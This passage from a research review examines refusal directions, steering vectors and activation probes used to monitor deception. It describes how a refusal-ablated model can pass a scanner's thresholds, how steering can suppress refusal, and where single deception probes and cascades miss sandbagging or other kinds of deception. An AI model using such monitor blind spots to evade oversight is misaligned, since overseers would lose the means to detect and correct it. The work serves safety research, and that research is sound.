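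The scanner's fourth error was on a version of Gemma 2 9B whose creator had tried to remove its refusal direction. Messenger reports that a second check catches this model by comparing its directions with those of the original. However, at the layer where the original's separation was largest, the cosine between the two models' directions was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%. Both values are within the scanner's stated limits of 0.8 and 20%, so the model should pass. The check also needs a trusted baseline from the same family.

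### Comparing families through anchors

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, give different families shared coordinates by describing each direction through its similarity to a fixed set of prompts, called anchors. They run 300 anchors through each model and compute

u = Âv

where v is a direction of length 1 and each row of Â is one anchor's activation, centred and scaled to length 1. Each of the 300 numbers in u is the cosine between the direction and one anchor.

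Suppose model A has anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a harmfulness direction of (0.6, 0.8). Model B is model A rotated by 90°, so its anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and its direction is (−0.8, 0.6). The raw directions have a cosine of 0, but both have anchor coordinates u = (0.6, 0.8). The method also works for models with different numbers of dimensions, because u always has one number per anchor.

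Kim and Han compared ten behavioural axes, including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity, in five model families. Directions for the same axis had a mean cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. They also trained detectors on four of the families at a time and tested them on the fifth. The mean AUROC was 0.74 when Gemma was the test family and 0.95 when it was one of the others.

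Detectors trained on Gemma alone had a mean AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, nearly as high as that of detectors trained on any other single family, so Gemma's low cosines don't show that it lacks these concepts. The mismatch may come partly from how the anchors are arranged in Gemma's activations.

The anchor method doesn't fit a map to the concept, so it has less room to create agreement than a fitted map. But three choices could still exaggerate the agreement:

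- Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximize agreement between families. Detection was about as good when they used the same relative depth in every model, so this choice probably matters more for the 0.79 than for the 0.95.
- Several axes compare different datasets. The toxicity direction, for example, separates toxic comments from news articles, so models could agree on it without agreeing about toxicity.
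- Within a model, the cosine between two projected directions is roughly a Mahalanobis cosine based on the anchors' covariance. It can therefore make distinct concepts look alike if they differ only where the anchors barely vary.

Addressing the last problem requires a test of discriminant validity. Kim and Han show different axes forming separate clusters in a plot, but they don't report cosines between different axes in different families, so it's hard to tell how much of the 0.79 is specific to each concept.

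Refusal is the most convincing safety axis because its harmful and harmless prompts come from the same dataset. Cosine similarities between the refusal directions of the four similar families were 0.87 to 0.94, and the refusal detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on XSTest and 0.81 on another new dataset. A refusal direction built from the other four families also steered Mistral. Moving from strong negative to strong positive steering raised Mistral's refusal rate from 64% to 86% with that direction, and from 58% to 89% with Mistral's own.

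### Whether a fitted map creates the agreement

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, learned a map between models directly. They ran the same texts through both and chose the matrix T that minimizes

‖X_target − X_source T‖

where each row of X is the activation for one text. Multiplying a steering vector from the source model by T gives a vector for the target model. They tested eleven concepts on Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. With mapped harmfulness vectors, 88 to 98% of the target models' answers were harmful, about the same as with their own vectors.

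The main experiment fitted T on the same contrasting pairs that defined the concept, which can guarantee agreement. If there are fewer texts than dimensions and no text's activation is a weighted sum of the others', T can reproduce every target activation exactly. It must then also map the source's difference in means to the target's, even if the two models represent the concept in unrelated ways.

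Huang and colleagues found that a random matrix doesn't transfer the seven concepts they tried, but this control doesn't address the problem because they didn't fit the random matrix to anything. Fitting T to mismatched texts, as Duan did, would be a better control. Huang and colleagues' second experiment, in which they fitted T on texts about one concept and used it to transfer another, is also a better control. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

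| Source → target | No steering | Map fitted on harmfulness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 36% |
| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 0% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3.1 | 4% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 → Llama 3.1 | 4% | 98% | 64% |

The average falls from 94% to 51%. The models seem to share some structure, since a map fitted without harmful prompts still transfers much of the effect. But close to half of the original result depended on fitting the map to the concept.

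### Which levels remain untested

The table lists each study's findings at each level. AUROC is only indirect evidence about direction, because an update that stretches all the scores equally changes the loading but not the AUROC.

| Study | Groups | Structure | Direction | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maruyama and Pace | Checkpoints | Holds | Turns, but still detects | Not tested | Fails for early directions |
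| Duan | Fine-tuned copies | Holds | Often fails | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shire and Kim | Public updates | Holds | Mostly holds | Often fails | Not tested |
| Messenger | Altered copies | Varies | Varies | Not tested | Fails in some |
| Kim and Han | Families | Holds | Holds in four of five | Not tested | Partly holds |
| Huang and colleagues | Families | Not tested | Partly holds | Not tested | Partly holds |

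The largest gap is that none of these studies tests whether one alarm threshold works across model families. Anchor coordinates would give probe scores a common scale, but a shared threshold still seems unlikely to work, given how often thresholds shift between versions of the same model.

These studies also leave open whether a concept has the same number of dimensions in each family. Kim and Han's sycophancy directions agree well between Llama and Qwen, but each direction pools a mixture of cases. Baez and colleagues found that factual and opinion sycophancy nearly coincide in Gemma but not in Llama. Comparing one pooled direction per model can't reveal such a difference.

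The evidence also covers only fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. Resolution, a research group that studies how models acquire character traits, argues that structure from pretraining reflects human-level behaviour and so can't stay the same all the way to superintelligence. Stability over Olmo's training is weak evidence that a harmfulness direction would survive that much change.

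## Consequences for steering with one vector and monitoring with one probe

When a single direction mixes several components, steering with it changes behaviour that the developer wanted to leave alone, and a probe that uses it can miss cases it was meant to catch.

### How a mixed vector moves everything it contains

Suppose later layers respond to honesty along a unit vector w and to refusal along a unit vector r. Adding αv to an activation changes the honesty signal by α(v·w) and the refusal signal by α(v·r). If v has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with w and −0.3 with r, raising honesty by 4 units takes α = 5 and lowers refusal by 1.5. Halving α halves both changes, so the developer has to change the vector to remove the side effect.

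Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether overlaps like this explain why steering can make a model less safe. They steered six Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and sent them harmful requests with and without simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85 to 91% of the variation in this effect. In the largest model, Qwen 32B, each 0.1 decrease in cosine similarity was associated with a rise of about 19 percentage points in the attack success rate per unit of steering strength.

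These figures come from the jailbreak with the clearest effect, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship. Still, the overlap seems to be a better guide to a vector's effect than the name of the trait. Steering towards anti-LGBTQ views made the models refuse harmful requests more often, apparently because that vector points partly along the refusal direction.

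### Side effects across seven areas of safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, provide the broadest measurements of side effects. Their 18 datasets cover seven areas: refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, epistemic integrity (such as resisting common misconceptions) and normative judgment (morality and politics). They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods, aiming to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then measured how far the scores on everything else moved:

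entanglement = √[average of (steered score − original score)²]

Squaring the changes means that an accidental improvement counts as much as an equally large deterioration.

Steering worked best at suppressing refusal, and it never closed more than 20% of the gap to a perfect score when used to reduce bias. Its side effects on reasoning were small, with scores moving by less than 2 percentage points on average, but social behaviours such as sycophancy deteriorated by as much as 76%. Suppressing refusal also lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

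Siu and colleagues removed refusal but did not strengthen it, because strengthening it tends to make a model refuse everything. Their refusal results therefore show only the side effects of a jailbreak.

One comparison suggests that some steering vectors mix components. Two methods reduced unsupported claims in Llama by a similar amount, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text while the other increased them. If side effects followed only from the change in the target behaviour, the two vectors should have had similar side effects. A side effect alone doesn't prove mixing, because a vector that captures only one component can also have side effects. For example, a model that becomes less willing to refuse may also become less willing to disagree with the user.

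Conditional steering limits side effects by adding the same vector only when the prompt's activation is similar enough to a reference direction. For refusal, this made side effects much smaller while keeping the full effect of unrestricted steering. It worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions, so the condition triggered when it shouldn't have.

### Taking a steering vector apart

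The obvious repair is to subtract the unwanted part:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

In the honesty example, v′ no longer affects refusal. Its effect on honesty per unit of strength becomes 0.8 + 0.3(r·w). This effect stays at 0.8 if the honesty and refusal directions are at right angles, rises to 0.86 if their cosine is 0.2, and falls to 0.74 if it is −0.2.

Li and Kasneci (2026) found in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that subtracting the standard refusal direction often helps little. They steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness under seven attack scenarios. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

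| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The last column shows their own method, which searches for the direction to remove by adjusting a unit vector to make refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, subject to two constraints. The edited vector must have nearly the same effect as the original on prompts about the target trait, and it must not make refusals of harmless requests more likely. Without these constraints, the false-refusal rate in one Llama test rose by 50 percentage points.

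The edited vectors had 105% of the original effect on the trait in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. Values can exceed 100% if the removed part opposed the intended effect, as in the honesty example. Rescaling the edited vector to its original length may also have contributed. The improvement also held for three kinds of attack that the search hadn't used.

Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight directions from one vector. Removing two lowered attack success slightly more than removing one, but it also cut the effect on the trait by more than half. Removing four or eight was no better than removing one on any measure. This test can't show that the harmful part is one-dimensional, although Li and Kasneci take the results as support for treating it that way. Removing any number of directions from a single fixed vector subtracts one vector in total, at right angles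 to what remains. Removing that one direction would have given the same result, so the differences must come from how well the search worked.

They did establish that some vectors have nearly the same effect on the trait and much less effect on safety. This fits the proof that many different steering vectors can produce the same behaviour, which lets a developer choose one with fewer side effects.

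Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, split a vector into parts without deciding beforehand what to remove. They paired each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples, and trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences. They then used each feature as a separate steering vector. A vector for "unsafe" text split into features for cyberattacks, explosives, disinformation, emotional manipulation and objecting that a request is illegal. The original vector pushed towards both unsafe content and refusal, which may explain why it had so little effect. Removing the refusal part strengthened the vector's effect considerably at one layer of Qwen, but much less or not at all in the other three settings.

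To measure consistency, they steered the answers to 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and calculated how similar the names were. The parts scored higher on average than the whole vector in seven of eight settings. For unsafe text at a middle layer of Llama, for example, the average similarity was 0.19 for the whole vector and 0.55 for the parts. In the exception, the whole vector was already almost entirely about cyberattacks. Some of the gain comes from filtering, because language models chose which parts to keep. The same filter made a random selection of individual differences more consistent.

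### Predicting when steering will fail

A developer can often tell from the training activations whether a steering vector will work well. The vector is the average of the differences in activations between paired positive and negative examples. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and reports that individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average for the six most steerable behaviours, but were scattered or even at right angles to it for the six least steerable. Behaviours whose differences agreed more closely in direction also had fewer prompts on which steering backfired.

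Mixed components lower this agreement. If the differences come equally from k unrelated components and there is no noise, each difference has a cosine of 1/√k with the average, which is 0.71 for the two kinds of dishonesty in the two-number model and 0.5 for four components. A single component with a lot of noise can also give 0.5. Low agreement is therefore a warning that steering may be unreliable, but the developer has to look for clusters among the differences to find out whether the cause is mixed components or noise.

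Separation between the positive and negative examples is another predictor. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured it in six models and 38 datasets with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

Here μ is the steering vector, and steerability is how much each unit of steering strength raised the log-probability of the desired answer relative to the undesired one. Within each model, steerability had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with SNR and a nearly as high correlation with agreement among the differences.

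The number of dimensions that the differences occupied correlated only weakly with how easily a behaviour could be steered (0.16 to 0.39). The correlations were positive, so behaviours with more dimensions were if anything slightly easier to steer. The estimate also counts dimensions unrelated to the behaviour, such as the topic of the prompt, so this result doesn't show that unidimensionality is irrelevant to steering. It does suggest that developers should measure agreement and separation along the vector they plan to use, rather than count dimensions. All these results are correlations from multiple-choice questions, and good steering on those doesn't guarantee fluent text.

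### One intervention for each category of harm

If different harms have different directions, a vector for each category might work better than a general one. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared general interventions with ones specific to cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity. It tested three steering methods and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model's weights to favour safe answers over unsafe ones.

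DPO transferred best across categories, particularly from a single category to safety in general. Among the steering methods, flow-based steering transferred best from general training to single categories. The two methods that add a fixed vector transferred little, and training them on one category sometimes made the model less safe in general.

That last result fits the idea of category-specific directions, but the fixed vectors had so little effect here that there was little to transfer. Against one role-playing jailbreak, they lowered attack success from 41.1% to only 40.7% and 40.9%, while flow-based steering lowered it to 30.8% and DPO to 2.7%. DPO also transferred well, which suggests that the categories share something, even if a single fixed vector from this dataset doesn't capture it.

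DPO's protection weakened sharply after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, with attack success rising from 2.7% to 43.6%. Guan and colleagues conclude that steering is most competitive when safety data are scarce but high-quality, though in their tests this applied mainly to the flow-based method.

### What a single probe can miss

A deception probe can do well on a test set and still miss nearly every case of one kind of deception. Suppose deception comes in two kinds, A and B, such as fabrication and concealment, and each shifts activations by 3 standard deviations, at right angles to the other. A developer trains a probe mostly on A, and its direction has a cosine of 0.95 with A and 0.31 with B. A difference in means would give roughly this direction if the training set had three examples of A for every one of B.

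Deception of kind A raises the score by 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 standard deviations, and kind B raises it by 0.31 × 3 = 0.93. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average honest score. The share of cases detected is then

Φ(shift − threshold)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution below z.

| Cases | Average shift in score | Detected | AUROC |
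|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 2.85 | 70% | 0.98 |
| Kind B | 0.93 | 8% | 0.74 |
| Test set with 90% A and 10% B | mixed | 64% | 0.95 |

The overall figures don't show this problem. If deception in real use shifted to half kind A and half kind B, detection would fall to 39% with the same model and probe. Even with the original mix, kind B makes up a tenth of the deception but a quarter of what the monitor misses.

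Real probes can do even worse on a new kind of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had collected responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in scenarios about role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Another test ran these responses through five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using a separate probe for each model and scenario. The mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the same scenario but 0.468 on the other scenarios, slightly worse than guessing.

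That average includes some consistent reversals. Probes trained on role-playing had an AUROC of only 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging in all five models, so they usually ranked the deceptive answers below the honest ones. Flipping the sign would fix this, but the developer would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to flip it. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the small models were reading another model's deception rather than deceiving anyone. The probes may also have learned the format, because the role-playing examples were free-form conversations and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice.

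A probe can fail to transfer even when the activations contain the information it needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reduced activations to 100 principal components and tested deception probes on three new scenarios.

| Scenario | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the scenario itself, within the 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a lie | 0.874 | 0.936 |
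| Insider trading, reporting to a manager | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The 100 components contained enough information to separate deceptive from honest answers in every scenario, but the original probe used the wrong direction within them. Some of the improvement may come from a newly trained probe fitting quirks of each scenario.

### Matching probes to kinds of deception

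The natural response is to train a probe for each kind of deception. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* tests this in Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish the model's activations on factual statements after an honest instruction from its activations on the same statements after a dishonest one. Sixteen instruction pairs covered different kinds of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and lying under pressure.

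Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. A probe using a generic instruction to be honest or deceptive had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten test datasets, compared with 0.797 when using the best-matched probe for each dataset. The largest gain was on questions where the model had a reason to lie about well-known facts. The generic probe scored 0.374 on these questions, and the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

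These gains are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on it. On the smallest dataset, which has 54 cases, the best of 16 equally good, independent probes would beat their average by about 0.13 through luck alone. Luck matters less on the larger datasets and for probes with similar scores, so it is unlikely to explain the gain of 0.32 on well-known facts. But a developer who has to choose a probe before the deception happens should expect less than 0.797.

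The researchers also correlated the 16 probes' scores, much as a psychometrician would correlate scores on 16 test items. The probes fell into four clusters. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 and were almost interchangeable. Another six, including those for concealment, partial truths and overt lies, correlated at 0.52 to 0.90. The shared training statements may have raised these correlations, but probes for harmless behaviours such as joking and role-play used the same statements and formed a separate cluster. A developer might therefore need only a few deception probes rather than one for each word that describes deception.

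### A pooled probe, an ensemble or a subspace

A monitor can cover several kinds of deception in three main ways. A pooled probe uses one direction trained on equal numbers of examples of each kind. An ensemble has one probe per kind and raises an alarm if any probe's score exceeds its threshold. A subspace monitor raises an alarm if an activation is too far from the average honest activation in any direction within a chosen subspace.

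The table extends the worked example. Each kind of deception shifts activations by 3 standard deviations in a direction at right angles to the others, and each monitor has an overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Labelled data needed | Detected, two kinds | Detected, ten kinds | What a reviewer learns from an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe | Examples of every kind, without type labels | 42% | 8% | The score is high |
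| Ensemble | Enough examples of each kind to train its own probe | 67% | 47% | Which kind is most likely |
| Subspace | Examples that span the kinds, and many honest ones | 55% | 26% | The activation is unusual |

The ensemble detects the most, but only if the developer raises each probe's threshold to keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%. Ten probes with a 1% false-alarm rate each would together flag nearly 10% of honest answers.

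The subspace monitor can catch reversals like the one between role-playing and sandbagging, because it responds to distance in any direction. If a kind of deception moved activations in exactly the opposite direction from A, the subspace monitor would detect 55% of cases, while the ensemble would miss nearly all of them. However, harmless but unusual answers also set off the subspace monitor, and a reviewer has to work out why.

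The pooled probe does poorly here because the kinds have nothing in common. If every pair of kinds had a cosine of 0.5, it would detect 61% with two kinds and 46% with ten. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on the strength of the general factor, which published work hasn't established for deception. Overall scores also depend on the mix of kinds in the test set. On a test set that is 90% kind A, the lopsided probe from the worked example detects 64% and the balanced pooled probe only 42%, so a developer who compared overall scores would choose the probe that misses kind B.

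### Whether the model needs the direction

Successfully detecting or steering a behaviour with a direction is weak evidence that the model relies on that direction. A stricter check is to ablate the direction and measure whether the behaviour becomes less common.

A direction can pass the first two tests and fail the third. For example, suppose the model uses a direction w, and the behaviour shifts activations by 6 standard deviations along it. A developer finds a direction u whose cosine similarity with w is only 0.5.

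- Detection: the shift along u is 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98.
- Steering: adding u moves the signal along w half as much as adding w would, so doubling the strength gives the full effect.
- Silencing: ablating u removes only 0.5² = 25% of the signal along w, and no setting can increase that.

Tests on refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 found this kind of mismatch. All the directions detected their behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 and could steer it. In Llama, ablating the difference in means reduced sycophancy, but ablating a logistic regression probe's direction had no clear effect. In Gemma, ablating the difference in means for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, apparently because that direction had picked up something else that varied a lot between prompts. Removing the largest source of variation within each class first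 gave a new direction, and ablating it lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

A direction may still matter even if ablating it leaves the behaviour unchanged, because later layers may rebuild the signal or the model may have a second copy of it. If ablation does reduce the behaviour, the test still needs a comparison with random directions, because ablation can also reduce a behaviour by damaging the model in general.

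A monitor doesn't need to pass the silencing test, because a probe can detect deception without controlling it. But a probe that relies on a correlate of deception may stop working once training or a new setting breaks the correlation. Silencing is therefore better evidence of how long a monitor will keep working than of how accurate it is now.

Steering with a probe's direction may be less reliable than monitoring with it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations but that steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting and controlling deception. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites an accurate critic model (AUROC 0.94) whose interventions could still make an AI agent less successful at its tasks.

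### Probes in deployment

Laboratories now use activation probes in their products. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed cascades, in which a probe that takes little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that takes more.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that resist jailbreaks about as well as small fine-tuned classifiers, with negligible extra compute. Combining the two worked better than either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Training concentrates on the tokens that matter most for the final verdict, so a probe can score the beginning of an answer as harmless until later text makes it harmful. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses designs more complex than a single linear layer, such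 as attention over tokens and running averages. A deployed probe can therefore be more complicated than one direction applied to one activation.

A cascade only partly solves the problem of missed components. If the developer loosens the threshold of the lopsided probe from the worked example to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe passes on 89% of kind A but only 24% of kind B. Even a perfect second classifier can't catch the rest, because it never receives them. A balanced pooled probe would pass on 68% of both kinds, so for the first stage, balance matters more than a high score on a typical test set.

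Guan and colleagues compared probes with text monitors on harmful answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The best text monitor had an AUROC of 0.996 and the best probe 0.982, but the text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe that averages over recent tokens. Thresholds were a bigger problem for the probes than ranking. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe with the highest AUROC had an actual rate of 19%, compared with 5.6% for the text monitor.

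They also used a probe to block answers from a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training had worn off after fine-tuning on harmless data. Blocking lowered attack success from 50% to 4.2% and raised over-refusal only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe used activations from a separate 32-billion-parameter model that had to process each conversation, so this setup lost most of the compute savings.

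Text monitors can detect harmful answers more easily than deception, because the harm is visible in the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detected sabotage and deception better than every text monitor given only the model's actions, and that the probes worked better in more capable models. It recommends probes for any deployment of a potentially dangerous model, but warns that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

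### The case for keeping one vector

A single vector takes few examples to make. About 150 pairs gave a stable vector for most of the 36 behaviours in Llama 2. Adding a vector or calculating a dot product takes almost no compute while the model runs.

A single vector or probe is easier to audit than a set of them. A developer can check one vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction before using it, test its side effects once, and recalibrate one threshold when the model or language changes. Sixteen probes in 14 languages would need 224 thresholds, and every model update could shift all of them. A developer who can't maintain that many may be safer with one well-calibrated probe than with an ensemble whose false-alarm rate is unknown.

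One vector is often enough for steering. Many different directions have the same effect on whether a model refuses harmful requests, so extra vectors add little. The case for using one vector is weaker for honesty, since directions for specific kinds of truth steered slightly better than a general one in the one direct comparison. The case for using one probe to monitor deception is weaker still, because steering harder can compensate for a poorly aligned vector, but making a monitor more sensitive causes more false alarms.

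A single vector can still be tested separately on each kind of case. In the worked example, 20 labelled cases of kind B would have been enough to reveal the problem, because the probe would have caught about two of them, compared with 14 out of 20 for kind A.
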